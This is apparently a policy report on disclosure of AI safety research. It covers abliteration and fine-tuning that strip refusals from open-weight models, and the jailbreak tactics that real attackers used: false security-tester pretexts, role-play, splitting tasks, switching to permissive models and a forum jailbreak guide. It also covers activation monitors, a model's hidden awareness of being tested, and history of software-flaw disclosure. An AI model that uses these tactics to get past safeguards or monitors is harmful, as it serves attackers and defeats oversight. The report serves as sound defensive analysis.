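The totals differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Lin's team began with 1,218 models that it knew lacked safeguards, then used a program to infer, from parent models and training data, which others also lacked them. It tested 84 of the flagged models and confirmed that none had safeguards. But it also counted models whose developers never trained them to refuse, such as Mistral-7B and GPT-Neo. The ten most popular models, including those two, account for nearly half of the 179 million downloads, so that total is a poor measure of safeguard removal.

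Sokhansanj's figure is closer to what people usually want to know, though the search terms included "roleplay", which also catches models made for fiction. The 43.1 million downloads are only slightly more than the 38.4 million for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a popular ordinary model. Download counts also don't show how many people use a model, because someone who rents a new cloud computer for each session may download it dozens of times, while someone else may download it once and use it for years.

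10a Labs had GPT-5 sort 17,727 search results and didn't check its accuracy against human judgments. Separating originals from copies is still helpful, because most copies are compressed versions that run on a home computer. NPR's count of 6,000 abliterated models probably includes such copies, since a few months earlier 10a Labs had found only 3,471 originals made by any method, including abliteration. NPR reported about 600 abliterated models for 2024, so the number grew roughly tenfold in less than two years.

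The copies also make the models very hard to withdraw. One account that had posted 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but other accounts and websites still offer copies of the same models.

The altered models mostly do what their makers advertise. Sokhansanj tested 20 of them, and they complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for unmodified models. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot test in which Tech Against Terrorism found almost no guardrails left on abliterated models.

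### What fine-tuning already allowed

Before abliteration became common, one team used fine-tuning to remove most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, according to Sokhansanj. Another did the same to Llama 2 with only 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card. A serious criminal willing to spend $5 to remove safeguards would probably also spend $200.

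The early figures support Arditi and colleagues' forecast. The number of new models without safeguards had been rising since April 2023, more than a year before their paper. By March 2025, Lin and colleagues could attribute 1,620 models to training or fine-tuning and 548 to abliteration. Abliterated models also complied with fewer harmful requests in their tests, 68% compared with 78% for fine-tuned models, though they tested only a dozen of each.

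Then, in November 2025, a programmer's free tool that automates abliteration became popular. 10a Labs found that makers published about 89 original altered models a month before that and about 338 a month afterwards. The tool accounted for roughly 54% of the new models in early 2026. Excluding those, the monthly rate still rose to around 150, so some of the growth had other causes, such as the arrival of better open-weight models to alter. The number of people or groups making altered models rose from about 640 to at least 1,055. By May 2026, abliterated models outnumbered those made by all other methods on Hugging Face, according to NCITE, a counterterrorism research center at the University of Nebraska at Omaha whose research NPR cites.

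The tool depended on the finding, so the paper is partly responsible for this growth. Arditi and colleagues were right that they hadn't made anything newly possible, but they seem to have underestimated how many more people would remove safeguards once it became easy. That took about 17 months and someone else's programming, and a reviewer in 2024 could hardly have predicted it.

The harm done by the extra models is harder to estimate. Once one altered version of a small Llama model is available, further versions give a criminal almost nothing new. The method probably matters most in the days after a company releases a much more capable open-weight model, because people can strip its safeguards without first collecting training examples. It also helps people who couldn't have fine-tuned a model themselves, although they could already download one that somebody else had altered.

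Each release makes it easier for the next researcher to argue that others have already done the same. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) studied ten base models. Its author openly released abliterated versions of eight because similar ones were already public, and withheld only those of Gemma-2-27B. The author found no existing abliterated version of OLMo-2-32B but released five anyway, behind a gate that records who requests access and automatically approves everyone. Another researcher who wants to release an abliterated OLMo-2-32B can now cite those five as precedent.

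### What defenders got from the same research

Arditi and colleagues also used their finding to study the kind of attack string that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. In a small Qwen model, one such string suppressed the refusal direction and drew the model's attention away from the harmful request. They examined one string in one model, so the result is only a clue to how such attacks work in general.

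Developers should also have learned from the finding that their training leaves refusals easy to remove. There is little sign that they have solved the problem. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compared newer open-weight models with their predecessors and concluded that abliteration was "not uniformly" getting harder. Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an altered model has less to reveal. NPR reports that early research on filtering out material about biological weapons looks promising.

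The warning reached Congress in April 2026, when NCITE (2026) showed members what models without safeguards would produce. Arditi and colleagues had hoped their work would inform policy, but the demonstration needed only a model with its safeguards removed, which fine-tuning could have produced.

Monitoring is a more promising use. If a model's activations still represent a request as harmful after an attack has stopped the model from refusing, as one of the studies in *Minionese* found, a monitor that reads those activations could flag the request. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general tool built at Anthropic. One model describes another model's activations in words, and a third tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. A better reconstruction means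 that the description contains more information about the activations.

During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, though its answers didn't mention this. The tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the team checked its case studies with other methods. The team released its training code and finished versions of the tool for popular open models.

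Anthropic now relies more heavily on this kind of work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to safety work that could help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more. Anthropic now monitors deployed models with monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

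*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier. Neel Nanda, who supervised the refusal study, co-wrote it. If more of the field works on practical tools, its papers will probably become more useful to defenders, and some will also become more useful to attackers.

Who benefits from a published method depends largely on who has the model's parameters, because reading or changing a model's activations requires access to its internals. Only the developer has that access to a hosted model, so publication helps the developer much more than a criminal. With an open-weight model, both have it, and removing refusals is much easier than building a monitor that people can trust.

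### The argument over publishing interpretability research

Safety researchers were arguing about publication before the refusal paper appeared, but they mostly feared that a better understanding of models would help companies build more powerful ones before anyone could make them safe. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) concluded that there is no general answer, and that researchers should weigh how easily a particular finding advances safety against how easily it advances capabilities.

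The post was partly a response to a paper on Hungry Hungry Hippos (H3), a language model design whose inventors had drawn on interpretability research. Some safety researchers took the paper as evidence that their own field was speeding up AI. In a later discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan played down this concern. Other inventors had also credited interpretability, but as far as he knew, none of their ideas had contributed to the best models. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping as the networks get larger.

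Chan didn't conclude that researchers should publish everything. So few ideas last that each case provides very little evidence about the next, and one lasting idea could have a very large effect. A long record without harm is therefore less reassuring than it looks.

Potts is more confident that studying how models work internally improves them. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he credits the close study of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates parts of a text, with "numerous fundamental improvements". He counts this work as interpretability, though much of it was informal. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since a broader definition gives the field credit, and responsibility, for more advances.

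A reply to Hobbhahn and Chan's post proposed that researchers should treat interpretability with no more caution than any other field, holding back a finding when they strongly suspect that it advances capabilities. Others preferred to share sensitive findings within a network of researchers who promise not to use them to build stronger models. This would keep some of the benefits of openness, but it depends on members keeping their promises and excludes people who might have found a mistake.

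The rule about specific suspicions seems the better default, because most interpretability papers help neither side very much and a general policy of secrecy would have large downsides. But it wouldn't have stopped the refusal paper, which made no model more capable. Arditi and colleagues considered misuse and judged the added risk small. To do better, they would have had to predict how popular a tool based on their method would become, which depends more on programmers' habits than on neural networks.

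### What a military sponsor should want

DARPA wants interpretability to help the people who operate AI systems, and it has good reasons to let researchers publish most of this work. One stated aim of AI Forge is to create ways for frontier companies to invest in these problems themselves, and other companies can't adopt methods they can't read about. DARPA also warns that automated explanations can be fluent but wrong, which would lead operators to trust a system too much. Outside researchers are more likely to catch such errors if they can test the method on their own models.

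Its list of problems for AI control mentions activation steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs, as a possible way to correct an agent that strays. Arditi and colleagues used much the same technique to switch refusals on and off. A university that works on steering for DARPA may therefore discover better ways to remove safeguards, and it couldn't easily publish its methods for correcting agents without revealing those too.

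The military may want both the interpretability findings and the ability to use them to remove safeguards. An officer planning an operation has lawful reasons to ask about explosives or ways to disable a power grid, and a commercial model may refuse to answer. A military sponsor therefore has a reason to fund research on removing refusals, but it has little reason to keep the basic method secret, since thousands of examples are already public.

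The case for withholding is strongest for the details of a system in use. Suppose the Army runs an altered open-weight model with a monitor that reads its activations. An enemy who knew the model and which signals trigger the monitor could practice on a downloaded copy until an attack evaded detection. Publishing the general method wouldn't reveal those details, so the sponsor could keep them secret and still let the university publish its results on public models, including how often the monitor fails.

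The sponsor will find it harder to decide whether to publish a finding that substantially improves AI models. DARPA wants American AI to stay ahead, and a rival's laboratories can read an open paper as easily as American ones. But American companies would also learn from it, and Chan's experience suggests that officials would often guess wrong about which findings will matter. If they withheld every interpretability result that might improve a model, they would mostly withhold results that never do, and lose the outside checks that DARPA's operators need.

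## What real attackers have been seen to use

Evidence about whether criminals learn jailbreaks from papers comes mainly from AI developers, who can read conversations on their own servers, and from security companies that find hackers' files and forum posts. Experiments can show that a published jailbreak would work for a criminal, but not that any criminal learned it from a paper. In most known cases, the attackers lied to the model about their purpose, hid it, or switched to another model.

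### What the developers report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included suspected state spies, criminals and spyware sellers. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so they aren't typical of misuse, but advanced methods would be most likely to appear in them.

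| Attackers | What they wanted from Claude | How they got around the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Hid the purpose and split the work across sessions |
| An Iranian malware developer | Spyware and phishing pages | Broke projects into harmless-looking programming tasks |
| A Chinese police academy student | Advice on controlling ten private citizens | Asked again after a refusal |
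| A local Chinese state security bureau | Daily briefings on dissidents | Had Claude play an intelligence analyst |
| A platform serving virologists in countries where Anthropic offers no service | Help with research that could make a virus more dangerous | Sent requests that Claude would refuse to a more permissive model |
| A French-speaking hacktivist | Help breaking into political organizations | Used stolen API keys, which give software access to a model at the owner's expense |

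These methods require very little knowledge of how AI models work. Claude refused nine out of ten of the Iranian developer's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards did worse once the developer broke the work into pieces. Anthropic doesn't say where any of the six learned their methods, but the state security bureau wrote up its workflow, including the role-play, as a manual so that colleagues could repeat it.

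Attackers told the same lie in several other cases. A hacker who broke into Mexican government systems told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty, a reward for reporting flaws, according to Claims Journal (2026). *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) describes attackers who repeatedly told a coding agent that they were running legitimate security tests. Real security testers say the same thing, so Anthropic routes riskier requests through a program that verifies defenders, according to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026).

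In the clearest example of trial and error, an AI laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to get Claude's hidden reasoning as training material for its own model. Most failed, and the laboratory built a larger operation on the techniques that worked. Google reported similar attempts on Gemini in February 2026 and traced them to researchers and private companies. These attackers could understand an academic paper, whether or not they used one.

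Google also found that underground AI services relied on jailbroken commercial models. Customers of these services don't need to know a jailbreak themselves, because the seller can use one working method for all of them.

Several of the operations Anthropic disrupted used openly published attack software, either PentAGI and similar free frameworks or modified versions of them. These frameworks use AI agents to carry out the stages of a network attack. They don't jailbreak models, so their use isn't direct evidence about jailbreak papers. But abliteration also spread fastest after a programmer automated it. Attackers seem to adopt finished tools much more readily than methods they would have to build themselves, which makes releasing maintained attack software riskier than publishing a paper about it.

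### Jailbreak lessons in Boko Haram

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in their article on jailbreak disclosure that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, was reportedly training its members to jailbreak AI models. The claim comes from a study by Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who held 57 interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria. The interviews took place in 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

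In HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, former members of the faction allied with Islamic State described repeated visits by foreign operatives between 2023 and 2025. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. The trainers provided laptops and explained how to prompt and jailbreak AI models. Members of the rival faction said they had received AI training from other jihadist contacts. According to ASIS International, both factions set up units of five to 20 people to question the models for commanders. When a model refused, these users could ask the foreign trainers for help or switch to another account.

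The training very probably happened, since members of two rival factions gave similar accounts. How well it worked is less certain because the evidence consists of people's memories. Former members described stronger explosives and better use of small units, but Juelich doesn't claim that AI enabled any attack the group couldn't otherwise have carried out. ADF Magazine quotes her as writing that users had circumvented "some safeguards", but she didn't test whether the same tactics would work against the latest ones. She infers from the way Islamic State spreads technical skills that similar training has "likely reached other affiliates".

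Nobody has established where the trainers got their jailbreaks. They might have found them in papers, copied them from a forum or discovered them by experimenting, and a commander who attended a lesson in a camp probably wouldn't know. The case weakens one argument for publication, that few dangerous people can understand a technical paper. A single trainer who understands it can teach dozens who can't, and can help them again when the method stops working.

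### Two Russian-speaking criminals

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also wrote that Russian cybercriminals had already used jailbreaks. Two investigations support this, although both identify the criminals only as Russian speakers.

Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes the better documented case. A man the company calls bandcampro had left his working files exposed online. He ran a Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers, posing as an American patriot, and used Google's Gemini to write posts, manage servers and guess passwords. He got past the safeguards by claiming to be an authorized security tester, and the tool's memory carried that claim into later sessions.

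Trend Micro had the files and, for its follow-up, *Six Minutes to Compromise*, more than 200 session logs, so it is well established that the jailbreak worked. The attacker's results were modest for so much automation. He cracked 29 website administrator accounts, infiltrated at least one company and emptied at least one cryptocurrency wallet.

Trend Micro doesn't trace his method to a paper or forum. It says that writing in a language other than English helped him evade the safeguards, but the logs don't show whether he used Russian for that reason or because he speaks it.

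The other man calls himself Trim. Maor (2026) recounts in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* that Trim posted a guide to jailbreaking Claude Opus on a Russian-language crime forum in March 2026. Most of its six named techniques either deceived the model about who was asking or retried a refused request in a milder form. Another forum member replied in technical detail that they worked. In June Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, a product that scans websites for weaknesses and uses Claude Opus 4.8 to work out how serious they are.

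Trim did publish the guide and advertise the product, but for most other details Maor, who works for the security company Cato Networks, relies on Trim's own posts, including his boast that one technique works in 90% of cases. Trim was trying to build a reputation on a crime forum, so he had good reason to exaggerate. He presented the techniques as ones his income depended on, which suggests experience, but he could have taken the ideas from anywhere.

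Trim also said he had adapted a leaked system prompt from Claude Fable 5. A system prompt contains the instructions a model receives before the user writes anything. Maor considers the leak enormously significant because it would reveal the rules an attacker has to get around, but that seems overstated, since Anthropic also trains its models to refuse and runs separate filters. Trim used the adapted prompt with Opus 4.8, and Maor gives no evidence that Trim broke Fable 5.

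OpenAI's *Russian-speaking malware tooling* (2025) describes an older case that is often mentioned alongside these. The company reports banning accounts that tried to develop malware, and links them to criminal groups through posts in a Telegram channel. This is good evidence that such groups used ChatGPT, but asking a chatbot for code that ends up in malware isn't necessarily a jailbreak.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

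Researchers were already studying the gap between academic attacks and real ones before criminals used chatbots much. Many academic attacks use gradients, which measure how each small change to an input would alter a model's output. A program can use them to find the most damaging change almost directly. Zou and colleagues built their jailbreak strings this way. Calculating gradients requires the model's parameters.

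In "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2023), Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry argued that research had drifted away from what attackers do. They couldn't identify a real attacker who had used gradients, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect network intrusions. An outsider usually can't see such a system's parameters or send it test inputs, and can't freely adjust the features of network traffic because they depend on one another. Under these limits, simple changes made blindly are more practical than changes based on gradients.

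If this is right, most attack papers describe methods that criminals don't use, so publishing them does little harm. Publishing them may not help defenders much either, because those who prepare for gradient attacks are preparing for attacks they are unlikely to face.

One reply is that an attacker can reach the same weakness without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes, keep the best and repeat. This is the same strategy with a slower way of choosing the next step. Attackers may therefore still learn about a weakness from a paper that used gradients to find it.

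None of the attackers in the 2026 cases described here computed gradients, which fits the title of Apruzzese's paper quite well. But some of them now search as systematically as an academic would. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic disrupted had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. If a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until nothing detected it. This is very close to the gradient-free search in the malware study, and the agents did it with little human effort.

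Lack of skill is also becoming a weaker explanation for the gap, because coding agents can rebuild published jailbreaks for criminals who can't do the mathematics themselves. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based partly on how much the model contributed. The share at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. Technical skill was only weakly related to the other parts of the score, with a correlation of 0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

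Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco researchers recovered hackers' AI logs and found that experienced hackers gained a lot, while novices struggled to get beyond building tools. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding, because Anthropic's score measures how worrying the requests were and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Bandcampro, for example, did 11% of the work himself and Gemini did the rest, yet he stole relatively little.

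The better explanation for the gap is that attackers haven't needed anything harder. They have no reason to spend a day running an optimization program if a false story works, and they can switch to another model if it doesn't. Trim's guide listed other models to try when Claude refused, ending with an open-weight model with its refusals removed. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu did the work on two of Anthropic's weakest models because filters blocked it on the stronger ones.

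This could change for tasks that only the best-defended models can do, because an attacker whose false story fails against those models has a reason to look for a stronger published attack. The record so far is therefore better evidence about attacks on weakly defended models than about what a new universal jailbreak for a well-defended one would do.

### Why so few cases lead back to a paper

Developers can report only the misuse they detect. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's own tools and staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources as the ways it finds cases. A careful attacker whose requests look ordinary may never appear in the figures. The platform for virologists also used an arrangement under which the provider keeps no record of conversations, which hid its users' questions.

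Developers also can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a mass surveillance system for the country's intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the finished system runs on local models, so the ban had no effect on it. An attacker who built a gradient attack from a paper would probably use a local model too, because the attack requires access to the model's parameters.

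Even a complete chat log records only what the attacker typed, not what they had read beforehand. Reports rarely name the source of a method, and security companies have a commercial interest in which incidents they publicize. Gambit, which uncovered the Mexican breach, published its research on the day it announced $61 million in funding.

The absence of traced cases is only weak evidence that attackers don't use published research. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 20 known attackers all learned their methods from papers, and that investigators had a 5% chance of discovering this in each case. The chance that they would find no link to a paper in any of the 20 cases is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

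An attacker's method is weak evidence of where it came from, because academics and criminals use many of the same ones. Role-play and false pretexts, for example, appear in papers, on forums and in the chats of people who thought of them on their own. About eighteen months of records also can't rule out a rare but very harmful use of a paper.

These cases also offer little support for more secrecy. Withholding academic papers would hardly have stopped someone from telling a chatbot that a break-in was a security test. Developers could reduce the uncertainty by comparing prompts from banned accounts with a library of published attacks, then reporting how many matched and whether the matches began before or after publication. A sharp rise in matches just after publication would be much better evidence than anyone has now, though a match wouldn't prove that the attacker had read the paper.

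## What records of software flaws show about disclosure

Hardly anyone knows when attackers first learned a particular jailbreak or where they found it. Ordinary software has much better records. Public databases record when someone reported a flaw, when the company fixed it and when attackers began to use it, so economists can compare what happens under different kinds of disclosure.

### From secrecy to deadlines

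In November 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled a sizable part of the early internet. DARPA responded by setting up the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Researchers could report flaws to the center, which passed them on to the software companies and warned the public once there was a fix. But a company could take as long as it liked to fix a flaw. Happe and Cito (2025) recount in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* that companies often delayed disclosure and sometimes threatened to sue the researchers.

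Some researchers turned to full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw without telling the company first. The mailing list Bugtraq had carried such reports since 1993, and the practice grew in the early 2000s. Companies hated it, and in 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called it "information anarchy" and blamed published attack code for that year's worms.

Coordinated disclosure was the compromise, and it works because of the deadline. The CERT center adopted a limit of 45 days in 2000. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' software, gives a company 90 days to release a fix. If the company meets that deadline, Google waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. A company can ask for 14 extra days. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the software's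 makers, allows 120 days.

Project Zero normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, but only 7 if attackers are already using it. Secrecy protects users much less by then, and those who know about the danger can at least switch the product off.

In the worked example of a jailbreak, private reporting lost its advantage once more than one developer in seven missed the deadline. Companies that received reports from Project Zero did much better. By its own count, they missed only one deadline in 2021 and took 52 days on average to fix the flaws it reported that year, down from about 80 days three years earlier. But most of these were large companies responding to Google, and a student who writes to a small company has less influence.

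### What publication does to repairs and attacks

The best evidence that publicity speeds up repairs is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). It combines records from the CERT center and SecurityFocus, the site that hosted Bugtraq, to compare how quickly companies fixed flaws before and after the public knew about them. On any given day, a company that had not yet released a fix was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public. Companies also fixed severe flaws sooner, and open-source projects were faster than companies that kept their code private.

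Publication also affects attackers, though less simply than either side of the old debate assumed. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used honeypots, decoy computers that record attacks, to follow about 300 flaws. Attacks rose suddenly and then faded when a company released a fix for a flaw that nobody had published, but fell when the flaw was already public. The rise probably happened because attackers can compare the software before and after a fix and work out what was wrong. A fix can therefore disclose a flaw even if the company writes little about it.

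Ransbotham and Mitra (2011), in *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, used security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. After immediate disclosure, attacks began sooner and reached slightly more of the clients, but the total number of attacks was slightly lower. In their later work, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, they again found that attacks spread faster and more widely, but found no change in the total. Full disclosure seems to have made attacks happen earlier more than it created new ones. The timing still matters because more systems lack a fix in the first week.

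The later study also found that full disclosure helped attackers more when researchers were reporting many flaws at once, which is when security staff are busiest. This is worrying now that AI tools produce so many reports. Between July and mid-October 2026, the security team for PHP, a programming language for websites, published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

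These studies share a weakness, which is that researchers choose how to disclose a flaw, so the flaws they publish immediately may differ in kind from those they report privately. The attack data are also about twenty years old, and attackers have become much faster. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, put the average time between a fix and the first known attack at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, and at 5 days for 2023. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, found that attackers had already used roughly three in ten of the flaws it added to its list in 2025 by the day those flaws were published. Both figures leave out the many flaws that attackers never use, so they don't describe a typical flaw. But when attackers do use a flaw, a user who waits a month to install the fix now has a good chance of installing it after attacks have begun.

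### How often two people find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret protects people only until attackers find it themselves. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people independently find the same flaw, and their estimates were quite different.

For the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records of more than 200 software flaws from a private group that had working exploits for them. The flaws stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of such a collection. By these figures, a government could keep a flaw secret for years with little risk that anyone else would find it.

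In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 software flaws, mostly in web browsers and the Android phone system. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are found by at least two different people within a year.

RAND counted flaws found by specialists who looked for ones that would last, while the other team counted flaws in popular products that many people were examining for rewards. Neither team could count the flaws that criminals and foreign spies found and kept to themselves, so both rates may be too low.

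In the worked example, private reporting was the best choice for a hosted model as long as the chance that attackers had the jailbreak was below about 23%. Both teams' yearly rates are lower than that, so private reporting remains the best choice whichever team is right. The comparison is rough, because the example uses the chance that attackers already have the jailbreak, not the chance that they find it later.

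Herr and colleagues found that nearly 14% of Android flaws were rediscovered within 60 days. At a steady rate of 20% a year, the figure would be about 4%. Most rediscovery seems to happen soon after the first discovery, during the period an embargo covers, probably because researchers follow the same trends and use the same new tools.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs roughly 70% of websites. In October 2026, its maintainers had to fix two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, while attackers had AI to help them. The flaws could let a stranger run programs on a web server without logging in.

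A developer had already noticed the first signs of one of these flaws in 2024 while repairing something else, but nobody knew how to turn it into an attack. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that work stalled for months because every possible repair had serious side effects and the security team needed consensus. The foundation calls this a "structural failure".

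That changed after OpenAI paid the security company Calif for an audit, which began on July 30, 2026. Calif reported a working attack on August 11, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. Another company, Wiz, reported it on August 24. Repairing it then became the foundation's top security priority. A private report was enough to achieve this without publicity, apparently because it included a working attack rather than just a suspicion. This strongly supports paying people to build attacks, but gives less support for publishing them.

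The discoveries also suggest that AI is making rediscovery more common. One case isn't enough to establish a rate, and the first two discoveries weren't fully independent, because OpenAI paid for Calif's audit. But if many researchers use the same few models to examine the same program, they will probably find the same flaws, and a criminal with a similar model may find them too.

The fix took 71 days from first report to release and changed 390 files. The maintainers gave it in advance to large web hosts and software distributors so they could protect their customers as soon as the news came out. The maintainers planned to publish on Thursday, October 22.

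On October 20, news of the flaws came out in several places at once, according to Daubois (2026) in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*. Someone posted about the flaws on the forum Hacker News, a screenshot of the attack tool circulated, and the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed that they were real. Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. The foundation believes the video helped others develop attacks faster, Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Daubois blames people who chose not to wait, but a forum user who broke the embargo later told Tom's Hardware, in *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, that they hadn't known about the restrictions, which bind only people who have agreed to them.

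The foundation couldn't respond at once because it was still packaging the fix. It brought the release forward by a day, to the afternoon of October 21 in Europe. Before then, Chainguard, one of the distributors with an early copy, gave the fix to its customers. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that the reports didn't hold up. The foundation objected that any attacker could now study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it.

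Lorenc's argument has some support. Riley (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* that Amazon's honeypots recorded an attempt to exploit the flaw on October 17. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned about the flaw, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real system. If the attacker found the flaw independently, secrecy was already failing. But an early release to one company's customers left everyone else no safer, and possibly worse off.

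The leak gave defenders poor information. Daubois found that the rumors were right about the flaws' severity but wrong about most of the details. The most repeated advice, to switch off a particular setting, helped with only one of the two flaws, so a website owner who followed it might have wrongly felt safe. Coordinated disclosure would have delivered the right advice together with the fix.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attack attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by late that night. New attack programs appeared within hours. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Amazon concluded that users should now install fixes within hours, rather than the 7 or 30 days many organizations allow.

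Yet very few of these attempts are known to have succeeded. Wordfence, a firewall that protects more than 5 million websites, had blocked over 74,000 attempts by October 22, with no confirmed break-in. Four days later, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, one researcher's honeypots had recorded 35 successful attacks, but he had set them up to be easy targets. A threat analyst at watchTowr said the whole industry had spent its AI budgets on the flaws for nearly a week and still had no reliable attack that worked everywhere. According to its chief executive, the security company Trail of Bits did have one that worked on ordinary servers, but kept it private.

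The most serious known attack came from a more capable group. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a suspected Chinese attacker who used AI to help build the attack and took full control of 25 servers. A researcher at Dream, the security company that discovered the campaign, explains in Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026) that the attacker had adapted the attack to a particular firewall and needed a second flaw, in Linux, to take full control. By the end of October, attackers had broken into Palo Alto Networks firewalls but were not known to have broken into any WordPress site, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (2026).

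Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concludes that the embargo largely held and that everyone was lucky the flaws were hard to exploit. Both conclusions seem right. The embargo kept the details from the public for ten weeks while the maintainers rebuilt a central part of PHP, but the details leaked two days before the planned release. Had the flaws been easier to exploit, even the one day between the leak and the emergency release could have been very damaging. When more people have to know about a flaw in advance, the time between telling them and releasing the fix should probably be shorter.

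Systems remained at risk after the release. The maintainers no longer repair versions older than 8.2, and Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a fix. Someone published a related flaw two days after the release, and Arghire's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) shows that a fix for it was still pending on November 19. Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws that day, including one that existed because the October repair was incomplete.

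### Flaws that governments keep

Everyone who knew about the secret flaw in the PHP case wanted it fixed, but a government that finds a flaw may prefer to use it. The United States chooses between repair and use through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the White House set out in a public charter in November 2017.

An agency that discovers a flaw the public doesn't know about submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), which informs the other agencies. They have five business days to accept the submitting agency's recommendation on whether to disclose it, or to object. If the agencies can't settle a disagreement, a review board decides, by majority vote if necessary. The board includes the Pentagon, the CIA and the FBI, as well as the departments of Commerce, Treasury, Energy, State and Homeland Security. Its members consider how widely people use the product,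 how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and what the government would lose by disclosing it. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government tells the company that makes the product, within seven business days where possible. If the government keeps the flaw secret, it has to reconsider every year.

This partly answers the objection that a sponsor is a poor judge of its own secrets, because agencies that don't spy also have a vote, though software companies, hospitals and the public don't. Agreements with foreign partners and other sensitive operations can also keep a flaw out of the process.

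Outsiders can't easily check how well the government decides which software flaws to disclose. The NSA stated in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That percentage doesn't show whether the other flaws were minor or affected half the world's computers. For 2023, the government reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws, including ten it had decided to keep secret in earlier years, but it didn't publish how many it kept.

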